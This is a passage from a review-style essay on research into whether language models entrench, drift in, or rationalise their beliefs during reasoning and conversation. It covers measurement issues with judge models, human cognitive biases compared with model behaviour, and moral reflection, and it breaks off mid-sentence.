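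DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, had the least entrenchment in the researchers' regression. That fits *Failing to Falsify* (2026), in which models with longer reasoning were less likely to choose tests that could only confirm their guess. The six models are now old, and newer reasoning models may well show less entrenchment.

### Does a steeper slope mean worse forecasts?

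He and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, their fitted line rises from slightly below 0.25 at a slope of zero to above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04, so the more entrenched setups did worse than always forecasting 50%.

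The association remained when the researchers adjusted for the model, prompt, type of question and reasoning method. But they go too far in saying they demonstrated that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, because each data point is a whole setup, and something else about the setup could affect both entrenchment and accuracy. They also ignored the sign of the slope and used only its size, so a model that moderated its beliefs counted the same as one that entrenched them. They found no such link for paper reviews, which they attribute to noise in conference decisions.

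A more direct test is whether reasoning makes a given forecast better or worse. If a model assigns 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, it is underconfident, and moving to 80% would improve its forecasts while producing a positive slope. He and colleagues found that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, except under the prior-conforming prompt. But they measured this by absolute distance, which rewards overconfidence. If a forecaster who is right 60% of the time raises their stated confidence from 60% to 100%, the average distance from the truth falls from 0.48 to 0.40, while the Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. Comparing the Brier scores of the first and last beliefs would show whether the added confidence was justified.

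### Other ways to get a positive slope

Models often open with something cautious, such as "there are strong arguments on both sides", and state their view more fully later. Suppose a model's real beliefs about two questions are 0.2 and 0.8 throughout, but its opening makes them look like 0.26 and 0.74. As the model states its view more fully, each score moves 0.06 further from 0.5, giving a slope of +0.25 without any change of belief. He et al. didn't test for this. They chose to measure expressed belief because that is what users see, so their results show that models *sound* more convinced as they go on.

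Random errors in the judge's scores have the opposite effect. If the judge happens to score a starting belief too high, the next score will probably be lower, so a high start seems to lead to a fall. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that for a perfectly rational reasoner, errors with variance $\sigma^2$ push the measured slope towards

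$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is the variance of the true beliefs. Their simulated rational agent scored −0.035 without a correction and +0.002 with one. He and colleagues don't mention this bias, but it works against their finding. Independent errors would hide entrenchment instead of creating it.

The errors may not be independent, however, because GPT-4o scored all the steps of a response in a single pass. An error that affects every score equally cancels out of $\Delta b$ and only pulls the slope towards zero. A more serious problem is that the end of the reasoning could have influenced the scores for earlier steps, even though the instructions told the judge to use only the current and earlier steps. If each score included a quarter of the next change in belief, the slope would be positive even for a rational reasoner. With a standard deviation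 of 0.25 for beliefs and 0.10 for changes, it would be about 0.03, close to the forecasting average.

The judge, GPT-4o, was also instructed to score *its own* belief as an independent observer, starting before it read any of the reasoning. That first score is GPT-4o's opinion of the question, whichever model did the reasoning. Models trained on similar text tend to lean the same way, so another model's argument would often push GPT-4o further in the direction it already leaned.

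So it matters whether GPT-4o mistakes fluent writing for good evidence. If it finds each additional paragraph convincing, its scores will keep moving towards the conclusion, which raises the slope whenever the conclusion agrees with the initial leaning. He and colleagues checked their judge against three other models and two people, whose scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. The researchers consider it highly unlikely that judge bias explains their results. But judges can agree on which beliefs are high or low and still share a tendency to find long arguments persuasive. The two people scored only 20 and 18 problems, too few to estimate a slope of this size.

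In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested judges on factual questions with and without the reasoning behind each answer. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted 38.2% of all answers when it saw only the answers and 65.8% when it also saw the reasoning. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 23.4% to 22.0%. But when the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges accepted more wrong answers. Nearly all of them also became more likely to reject an answer when the researchers interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts. Fluent reasoning could therefore have raised some of the slopes, especially for stronger writers.

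Researchers can avoid using a judge by reading a model's probabilities directly. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the probability that a small Qwen model gave to its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether it was right or wrong. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers tracked the answer the model eventually chose. But if the reasoning had separated right answers from wrong ones well, the probability should have risen more for the right ones.

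Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more confident. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), it was associated with lower confidence on questions with many correct solutions. Unlike yes-or-no forecasts, such questions give a model a reason to doubt that its list of solutions is complete.

### When the evidence is new

In the experiments by He and colleagues, the models received no new evidence except, in debates, the other copy's arguments. Akke and colleagues instead had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches, and gave them real measurements after each batch. Another model read the five models' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination.

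The slopes were negative at every step, even after correcting for random errors, so the models were overreacting to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. Estimating beliefs from the experiments the models chose, instead of from what they wrote, gave the same result. Gemma overreacted in a similar way to an adviser who disagreed with it. Entrenchment may therefore be mainly a problem when a model reasons alone, with nothing new to contradict it.

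### Answering the same question many times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale property to models that answer the same question repeatedly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B for a list of 100 answers to a multiple-choice question, each drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A model that assigns B a probability of 80% should write B about 80 times. The researchers told the models to ignore their previous answers, but those answers stayed in context, and the researchers could see how they affected each option's probability.

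The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers suggest that the growing list of answers gives the model a summary of its uncertainty. The model keeps writing B when the list is nearly all B and keeps mixing its answers when the list is mixed.

The drift that Kim and colleagues found differs from the pattern in the Martingale Score. They measured how far the average belief moved, regardless of which way it leaned at the start, so their result isn't evidence of entrenchment.

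Adding five *seed answers* to the prompt largely prevented the drift. These were answers the model had given when asked the question in the ordinary way. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama answered correctly. For the lists, the model's answer is the option it wrote most often.

| Question set | One direct answer | List without seeds | List with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 61.2 | 46.0 | 61.2 |
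| School science (AI2-ARC) | 80.5 | 62.6 | 80.7 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 78.0 | 50.0 | 78.0 |

Stabilising didn't make the answers more accurate. Without seeds, the settled answers were 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate than one direct answer, and adding seeds only restored the starting accuracy. OLMo also did worse without seeds on all three sets. The drift may not have caused the loss, because asking for a list of random draws could have lowered accuracy from the first line.

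The paper claims better coherence "without sacrificing accuracy", which is true of the versions with seeds or extra training but not of a model that settles by itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true. For example, a model that writes B a hundred times with complete certainty has the martingale property even if the answer is C.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the context grew. They wrote questions on which any option the model chose would count as correct, so the test didn't also measure its knowledge. Making models larger didn't by itself improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. That training also led to more logical failures.

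### Long conversations and long reading

Other people's arguments in the context can move a model away from its starting opinion. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. The discussions covered moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. They were either debates, in which two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds, or persuasion attempts, in which only one model tried to convince the other. The reading task used political texts of up to 80,000 words.

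The table shows how often the stated position changed. The persuasion column is for a persuader who relied on facts.

| Model | After debate | After persuasion | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

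After a debate, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original position on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading a political text moved models towards its politics. The models' actions changed too. When GPT-5 had to choose between tools that implied different positions, its choice changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. Stated positions shifted early in the conversations, while actions kept changing as the conversations grew longer.

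Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the discussion. The main results don't include a comparison in which the model answered twice without a discussion in between, and a model near the middle of the scale could switch sides by chance. The researchers also chose safety requests on which two models had disagreed, and judgments about these may be less stable than most. But chance is a poor explanation for shifts as large as GPT-5's, or for changes that vary with a text's politics.

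The study doesn't isolate the effect of a model's own words, because after a debate the context contains the opponent's arguments as well as the model's. To see which parts of the reading mattered, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a selection of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed its position 90% of the time with the full text and 83% to 90% with up to 200 of those sentences blanked out. The general slant of the text seems to have been enough to shift the model's position, although the method could have missed relevant sentences that used different words.

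## Whether the mechanism matches the human one

A language model's judgment could shift to fit its earlier statements for at least six reasons. Only some of these resemble what happens in people, and more than one may operate at once.

### Six explanations

Holyoak and Simon proposed that people reach verdicts by *mutual adjustment*, in which the verdict and the arguments influence each other. Steering experiments give this idea some support in models. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards using a tool, it mostly invented facts in favour of doing so. But in most language models, the internal numbers for each word depend only on that word and the text before it. A verdict at the end of a transcript therefore can't change how the model processed a witness statement at the beginning, whereas recognising the word "bed" can change how a person sees its smudged first letter. The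 verdict can only affect what the model computes afterwards, such as its rating of the witness.

A *functional counterpart of dissonance* would be an internal signal that is triggered by a conflict between what the model has said and its other attitudes, and that leads the model to revise one of them. It could play the role that discomfort plays in people without the model feeling anything. The best evidence so far is that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved further after essays it had supposedly chosen to write. Finding such a signal and showing that suppressing it removes the shift would be much stronger evidence.

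A model might instead treat its own answer as evidence. If it can no longer see how it reached an earlier answer, that answer is still a clue to the truth. On questions of opinion, the answer is a clue to what the model thinks, much as in Daryl Bem's self-perception theory.

Or the model might continue the text as a consistent speaker would, because the people whose writing it learned from usually stand by what they have just said. It could do this without any belief about whether the earlier answer was right.

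In a *recognised experiment*, the model identifies a famous study, or a type of study, and produces the result it has read about.

Finally, the shift may be an artefact of wording or answer position. A model biased towards the word "yes" will give the same answer twice if "yes" is the consistent answer both times, even if its first answer has no influence on the second.

### What each explanation predicts

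The table shows what should happen to the shift towards an earlier answer under five conditions. The words in brackets compare each prediction with the results so far.

| Explanation | Answer hidden | Answer forged | Credited to another | Freely chosen | Not yet stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment | Mostly remains (untested) | Appears (untested) | Weakens (untested) | No difference (untested) | Already present (untested) |
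| Counterpart of dissonance | Disappears (fits) | Appears, if the model accepts the answer as its own (fits) | Disappears (mixed) | Grows (fits) | Absent (untested) |
| Own answer as evidence | Disappears (fits) | Appears (fits) | Depends on the other's reliability (mostly conflicts) | Grows for opinions (fits), not for facts (untested) | Absent (untested) |
| Consistent speaker | Disappears (fits) | Appears (fits) | Mostly disappears (mixed) | Grows (fits) | Absent (untested) |
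| Recognised experiment | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Grows, as in textbooks (fits) | Depends on the experiment |
| Artefact | Remains (conflicts) | Doesn't follow the forged answer (conflicts) | No difference (mixed) | Varies with wording (untested) | Already present (fits) |

The top row is untested because mutual adjustment is a claim about how a model rates the evidence, and the experiments that hid, forged or relabelled an answer measured confidence or the final answer instead. The closest results are some evidence against this explanation, since several models in the study by Sadhu and colleagues called a fact damaging to their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway.

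The "hidden" column relies mainly on Kumaran and colleagues, who found that Gemma became more confident when it could see its earlier answer. The "forged" column relies on experiments that planted answers, including one in which Wang and Koch planted moral judgments.

Results are mixed when answers are credited to someone else, because the experiments differ. Gemma's extra confidence vanished when the prompt credited its answer to another model, but essays about Putin shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them, and in debates several models moved towards the other side's answer. Gemma's result suggests that it doesn't treat answers purely as evidence, but this isn't decisive because the prompt included a warning about the other model's accuracy.

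Free choice has the weakest support of any column, because it comes from one model, GPT-4o, and mostly from one pair of wordings.

The consistent-speaker explanation fits as many cells as any other, but partly because it is flexible. It can account for models that stand by their answers in an interview and for models that back down in a debate, since people do both. To test it, researchers would have to predict, before running an experiment, which behaviour a new situation will produce. They could ask people, or another model, what a typical speaker would do next, and check whether the tested model's shifts match those predictions.

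### When an earlier answer deserves trust

Suppose a model spent ten minutes on a problem with two possible answers, and that this much work gives the right answer 90% of the time. It answered B, and the software then deleted the reasoning. A quick second look, which is right 70% of the time, now favours A. If the two attempts make their mistakes independently, the probability that B is right is

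$$P(B) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

The model should keep B because that answer records work the model can't easily repeat, though a person watching might call this stubborn. The same applies if the first answer drew on a web page or a long document that is no longer in the context.

Gemma's earlier answers, by contrast, contained only what it could work out again from the same text, so they gave it no such reason for extra confidence.

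Matyas and colleagues mention a related argument by the psychologist Fiery Cushman that people can rationally update their beliefs by rationalising their actions. Actions often come from habit, instinct or social norms, which contain information that deliberate reasoning can't reach directly. A person can recover some of that information by asking what would make an action sensible. The argument applies to a model only if its earlier answer drew on information that its later judgment lacks, which isn't the case if random sampling settled the earlier answer.

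So Wang and Koch go too far when they write that "ownership" is not a form of evidence. The positions they planted were false records, but the models could not detect this.

An experiment could separate trust in one's own work from imitation of a consistent speaker by varying what the prompt says about the earlier answer. A model that treats answers as evidence should give more weight to an answer that took ten minutes than to one that took ten seconds, whoever gave it. It should also ignore an earlier answer if the prompt says such answers are right only half the time. A model that imitates a consistent speaker might defend its answer in all these cases, because people often do.

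### Naming the experiment

In his PsyAgentBench study, Bose tested whether models show human biases only when they can identify the experiment. He ran each experiment with and without naming it to the model, and with both the textbook content and invented content of the same structure. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, a participant judges the length of lines after several actors all give the same wrong answer. Bose's invented version used strings of made-up symbols instead of lines.

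The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B when Bose gave it no personality to play. Conformity is how often the model gave the group's answer when the group was wrong. Anchoring is how far an arbitrary number pulled an estimate, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all the way). Framing is how much more often the model took a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains instead of losses. Sunk cost is how much more often it continued a failing project after an earlier investment.

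| Effect | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk cost | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Bose named the Asch experiment, GPT-OSS 120B went from never conforming to conforming far more than people do. In some of these replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials whether or not Bose named the experiment.

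Bose leaves open whether GPT-OSS 120B recognised the experiment and acted out its famous result. The model may instead have taken the word "conformity" in the name "Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction. He suggests giving the wrong name to see whether the model follows the name or the task, but he hasn't yet run that version.

The larger Llama model shows a clearer sign of memorised behaviour. When Bose named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, the model conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones. GPT-OSS 120B conformed in 96.7% of textbook trials and 85.8% of invented ones under the same conditions, so it wasn't relying only on the textbook details. The invented symbols were harder for the Llama models, though, which makes this comparison less exact.

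In anchoring, by contrast, the arbitrary number didn't affect GPT-OSS 120B's answer when the model could already give the true quantity, but the model copied the number when the quantity was invented. Copying may be sensible when there is no other information. The framing effect was larger on invented content. Memory of the original numbers can't explain that increase, but each version used only one scenario.

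The sunk-cost result looks most relevant to commitment, because the effect in people involves sticking with an earlier decision. GPT-OSS 120B showed essentially no sunk-cost effect in any of the 12 versions, including those with a personality. But the earlier investment was part of a story, not a decision the model had made. The prompt also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be cheaper. A model could easily show no effect on this test and still stick to its own earlier verdicts.

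Three other experiments had problems. In one about favouring one's own group, GPT-OSS 120B refused 10% to 24% of requests without an assigned personality and at most 4.4% with one, so refusals filtered the two sets of answers differently. In another about returning favours, the assigned personality determined nearly every answer. The last was about people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose used repeated answers from one model as the "others", and these were far more alike than answers from a group of people would be. The same lack of variety inflated the effect sizes in the Putin study.

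None of these experiments tested dissonance, but the unnamed Asch trials are relevant to it. The textbook task is among the best-known experiments in psychology, yet all three models ignored the group when Bose didn't name the experiment, so a familiar set-up wasn't enough to produce the famous result. Lehr and colleagues didn't name their experiment to GPT-4o either, which makes recognition a less likely explanation for the effect of choice. Recognition remains a possible explanation, because they tested a different model and the phrase "freely choose" may be a stronger cue. Running the Putin study with the right name, a wrong name and no name would help to settle whether recognition explains the effect.

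### Copying what people do

A model could also pick up a human bias from descriptions of it without recognising any experiment. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 reports of human behaviour and then asked the models for their own preferences.

In one study, researchers described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with equal value. They told two models that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and gave similar examples. These choices don't reveal a liking for Tenits, since 28 is more than 26. Both models still came to favour Tenits, and GPT-4o's replies always described people as preferring them. The bias weakened when following it would have cost the model money.

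The researchers then measured *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, using a number, λ, which is 1 when losses and gains count equally and 2 when losses count double. Qwen's average λ was about 0.93 after it read about an experiment whose participants favoured gains, and 1.74 after it read about one whose participants were loss-averse. GPT-4o's λ also rose, from about 1.07 to 1.24. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

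Scientific papers had a similar effect, even though they presented loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 after an abstract reporting strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one reporting hardly any. These results are weaker evidence of copying than those from the made-up experiments, because here the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that copied the paper was partly following that instruction, which the made-up experiments didn't include.

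These studies varied the prompt but not the training, so they don't show where GPT-4o's behaviour in the Putin study came from. They do suggest a test in which GPT-4o reads either a classic report that free choice increases attitude change or the 39-laboratory replication that found no such effect. If GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice were greater after the classic report than after the replication, it would look more like imitation of the literature than a drive for consistency.

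In people, the tendency probably has other causes as well. Lehr and colleagues point out that researchers have found consistency effects in animals that have no language, which can't have learned them from reading. A language model has to acquire the behaviour from text or later training, so the origin would be different even if the behaviour were identical.

### Words, positions and verdicts

A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" and "no" to "do you oppose?". Models often fail to do this, which researchers have called a yes–no bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 20 moral dilemmas to find out what causes it. The study used 1.35 million separate questions and 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

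For each dilemma, Huang compared how often a model endorsed an action when "yes" meant endorsement and when "no" did. The difference, $d$, is 0 for a consistent model and can range from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"). Huang measured it with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, then separated the pull of the word from the pull of its position:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

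Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 with "yes" first. Its word pull was −0.70 and its position pull −0.21, which implies a $d$ of −0.49 with "no" first. So it strongly favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever word came last.

That might still have been a real reluctance to endorse things. To check, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant "yes" and which came first. Sonnet 4.5's reluctance then became indistinguishable from zero, so its apparent moral leaning had come from the wording and order of the answers.

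Some newer models showed the opposite, favouring the affirmative verdict whatever word or symbol expressed it. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only −0.08, so an ordinary check would have found little bias. With neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which more reasoning reduced to 0.22. Claude Sonnet 5 had a pull of 0.26. Yes–no bias is therefore more than one phenomenon, and surface features explain only part of it.

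These pulls matter most when a model is undecided. Huang describes the probability of endorsement as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's leaning, $m$ is the pull of the answer format and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.1. If the model has no leaning, the format changes the probability from 27% to 73%. If its leaning is 0.5, the format changes it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. An effect of commitment could be just as hard to see on easy questions. A model that seems unaffected by its earlier verdict may simply have faced cases on which it was never in doubt.

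Huang asked every question in a fresh conversation, so the study didn't test dissonance or any effect of an earlier answer. But a bias toward affirmative verdicts could look like commitment. If a model is asked whether a lie was acceptable and then "do you still think it was acceptable?", it may answer "yes" both times because of that bias. An experimenter should sometimes phrase the second question so that the consistent answer is "no".

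This is less of a problem for the better-controlled experiments. Kumaran and colleagues kept the question the same and changed only whether the first answer was visible, so a fixed preference for one option should largely cancel out. As another safeguard, Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, and two models that classified the replies agreed on 99.3% of them.

### "Just" predicting the next word

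Cummins and colleagues object to describing the Putin effect in human terms. They call it "neither cognitive nor dissonant" and say Lehr and colleagues mix up levels of explanation. They argue that talk of selfhood describes the model as if from the inside, when its processing of the context is enough to produce the result.

Human terms can mislead. "Dissonance" names a cause as well as an effect, so anyone who uses it for a change in ratings has assumed the cause that the study is meant to find. But it doesn't follow that no cognition takes place in the model. Everything a person does depends on neurons, and psychologists still find it useful to explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals.

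Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, dispute the broader claim that a language model can't think because it is "just a next-token predictor". They compare this to saying that people are "just next-child producers" because evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. For example, to predict what a person will write next, it helps to represent what that person wants. They add that next-word prediction is no longer the only training models receive, since developers now also train them on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers.

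Hussain and colleagues also criticize the claim that a model can't think because it is "just a machine". The claim is true but uninformative if cognition is human by definition, and biologists have made progress by dropping that definition when they study animals. Hussain and colleagues want critics to name the capacity that models lack and say how to test for it.

They acknowledge that this reply has limits. They don't define cognition or argue that models have it, and they exempt critics who identify a specific deficit. The reply therefore counts against the general claim that the Putin effect isn't cognitive, but it doesn't affect the finding that the effect occurs even when the user supplies the essay.

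*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly argues that describing models as only next-word predictors reduces them too far, as calling them mere number crunchers would. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, regrets that readers took his use of "just" as a verdict on whether chatbots can have beliefs, and he distinguishes the bare language model from the chatbot built around it. The division into "your" turns and "my" turns belongs to the chatbot, so a bare model continuing a page of text has no earlier turn of its own to stay consistent with.

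*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two ways of explaining away apparent mental states in models, one based on how easily the behaviour breaks down and the other on how it came about. Both have appeared in the dispute over GPT-4o, where some have objected that small changes of wording alter a model's output and some have suggested that it copies human writing. The paper argues that neither is decisive and that both tend to assume their conclusions. Copying may explain why a model has a tendency without settling what the tendency now consists of, just as a child who learns to apologise by imitation may later mean it.

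In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from what the systems observably do and reject arguments that start from low-level computation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes the more cautious view that cognition isn't all-or-nothing and that failing one task doesn't prove a model lacks the ability altogether.

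None of these positions settles which of the six explanations is correct. If Cappelen and Dever are right that GPT-4o has real beliefs about Putin, those beliefs could have changed because of dissonance, because it took its essay as evidence, or because it found the essay convincing. If they are wrong, a model could still have an internal signal that detects conflict and triggers revision.

### Behaviour, computation and discomfort

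Much of the dispute becomes easier to follow once likeness of behaviour, of computation and of feeling are kept apart.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to compare, and even there models match people only partly. GPT-4o's views moved towards the essays it wrote, as people's do, but free choice affected GPT-4o in a way that it did not affect students in 39 laboratories. Models can also match people on one measure and differ on another. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, both GPT-4 and people did worst on open-ended questions, but people's confidence fell as the tasks became harder, while GPT-4's stayed high.

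Similar behaviour can also come from different computations, as Matyas and colleagues show directly. They built three kinds of simulated character on the same language model, each following a different theory:

- The Festinger character listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for any conflict with its behaviour, and chose a way to resolve it.
- The Aronson character, named after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, reacted only to conflicts that threatened its view of itself as moral or competent.
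- The Bem character looked for no conflict. It asked what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what such a person would do.

After the hard choice between two products, the characters' ratings of the chosen one rose by 1.18, 1.55 and 1.45 points, compared with 0.86 for people in the original study. These ratings alone don't show which character had looked for a conflict. The characters differed more after easy choices, when the ratings changed by 0.15, 0.29 and −0.50 points, compared with 0.47 in people. The −0.50 was the Bem character's, whose ratings fell where people's rose.

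The Festinger character also has a working functional counterpart of dissonance. When its program found a serious conflict, it recorded that the character was uncomfortable, and that record led to a change of attitude. Nobody would suppose that the program felt anything. Because Matyas and colleagues built this process by hand and told the model that people usually rationalise what they have done, the character proves that such a mechanism is possible but not that GPT-4o has one.

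According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, self-perception is better suited to explaining cases where people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance to cases where their beliefs and actions clearly contradict each other. If the same held for models, their responses to planted moral answers would look more like self-perception, because most models gave a planted answer more weight when it was close to their usual one and so contradicted it less. Still, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* cautions that a model designed to respond as people do need not share the cognition behind their responses.

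Researchers can measure felt discomfort separately from attitude change, at least in people. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, students wrote an essay in favour of a proposition and then reported the emotions they had felt while writing it. These reports are imperfect, but there is independent reason to think people have the feelings they describe. A model's report of discomfort, like its other output, is text that fits its context, and the model could produce it under any of the six explanations.

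In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested whether discomfort leads people to change their attitudes. They gave students a harmless pill before the students wrote an essay against their own views. Students who believed that the pill would make them tense could blame it for their discomfort, and their attitudes hardly changed. Researchers could tell a chatbot that it had taken such a pill, but if its attitudes also hardly changed, it might only be reproducing a result described in its training data.

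## Using models as partners in moral reflection

When a chatbot's verdict on a moral problem agrees with the principles it offers, whether that agreement is a reason to trust both depends on how it came about. Philosophers' standard account of how judgments and principles should support each other helps show what can go wrong when a model's first answer influences its later ones.

### Reflective equilibrium

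*Reflective equilibrium* is a state that people reach by adjusting their judgments about cases and their general principles to each other until they fit. John Rawls proposed it as a method of moral philosophy in 1971, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in the field. People start from their *considered judgments*, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either one.

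In the *narrow* version, the principles only have to match the initial judgments, with minor adjustments. Rawls preferred the *wide* version, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. These give people more chances to find something that contradicts their starting view. Without such conflicts, a person's beliefs can fit together simply because they ignored whatever didn't fit. The Quest students' verdicts and arguments fitted together well by the end, but about half of the students had reached the opposite verdict from the rest.

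Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added an *independence constraint*. Suppose someone judges that nobody should be very badly off, adopts a matching principle of justice, and defends the principle with a theory that nobody is responsible for their own choices. If they believe the theory only because of their original judgment, they have counted that judgment twice, and the theory adds no support for the principle.

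### A promise in two orders

Suppose a user has promised to help a friend, Tom, move flat on Saturday. On Thursday, the user's sister, who has had a hard month, asks for company on Saturday. Tom has two other helpers. The user could ask a chatbot for a verdict and then for the principles behind it, or for principles and then a verdict. The answers below are invented, but neither set would be surprising.

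| | Verdict first | Principles first |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The user can cancel | The user should go unless Tom agrees otherwise |
| Principle | A promise gives way when someone else's need is greater and the other person will cope | Only the person who received a promise can release you from it |
| Tom's two other helpers | Tom will manage without the user | Tom planned the day around three helpers |
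| The sister's hard month | She needs company now | She could have company on Sunday |

Both columns are consistent, so the model can correctly tell the user in either case that the principle supports the verdict. But in the first column, the verdict may have determined which principle the model chose and influenced how it read the facts. "Need" is vague, and a model that has already approved of cancelling can easily count a hard month as a need. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses *ambiguity collapse* to mean a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. The paper argues that this can cut short the user's own deliberation and replace the user's reasons with the model's. The argument is conceptual and isn't specifically about early verdicts, but an early verdict could fix a meaning before anyone has discussed it.

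So far, each principle has been tested only on cases it was chosen to fit. If the first is right, Tom could cancel on the user the night before the user's own move, without asking, because a needier friend had called. Many people would object to that. The second principle seems wrong when a user who has promised to meet someone for coffee can't reach them and has to take a child to hospital. Correcting for both cases brings the two columns closer together. A greater need can outweigh a promise, but the user should ask Tom first if possible. The corrections only help if the judgments about the new cases can contradict the principle. A model that has spent the conversation defending cancellation might find a reason to excuse Tom too.

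Some evidence suggests that the order of reasoning and deciding matters in moral questions. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. The models reasoned before deciding in some runs and explained their decision afterwards in others. Another model classified the reasons as being about outcomes, such as saving more lives, or about duties or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable.

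| Average over all models | Decide, then explain | Reason, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Share of outcome-based reasons minus share of duty-based reasons | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Models that decided before giving reasons saved the larger group less often, yet they appealed more to outcomes. This can happen because the outcome-based category includes reasons such as a person's future contribution to society, so a model could choose one doctor over five criminals and then cite the doctor's value. Samway and colleagues suspect that models did something like this, choosing by learned associations about types of people and then building a justification. Across models, reasons given before a decision also predicted choices better than reasons given afterwards.

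The averages don't establish that any particular verdict determined the reasons given for it, and Samway and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show causation. They also write that step-by-step reasoning tends to favour duty-based reasons, but on average outcome-based reasons were slightly ahead in both orders. Each test took place within a single reply, so it only partly resembles the promise example.

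### The case for seeking coherence

Trying to make one's answers fit together could still be a good way to find better answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical account of why a model can become more accurate by doing this, with no new information from outside. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ by how predictable each one is from the others:

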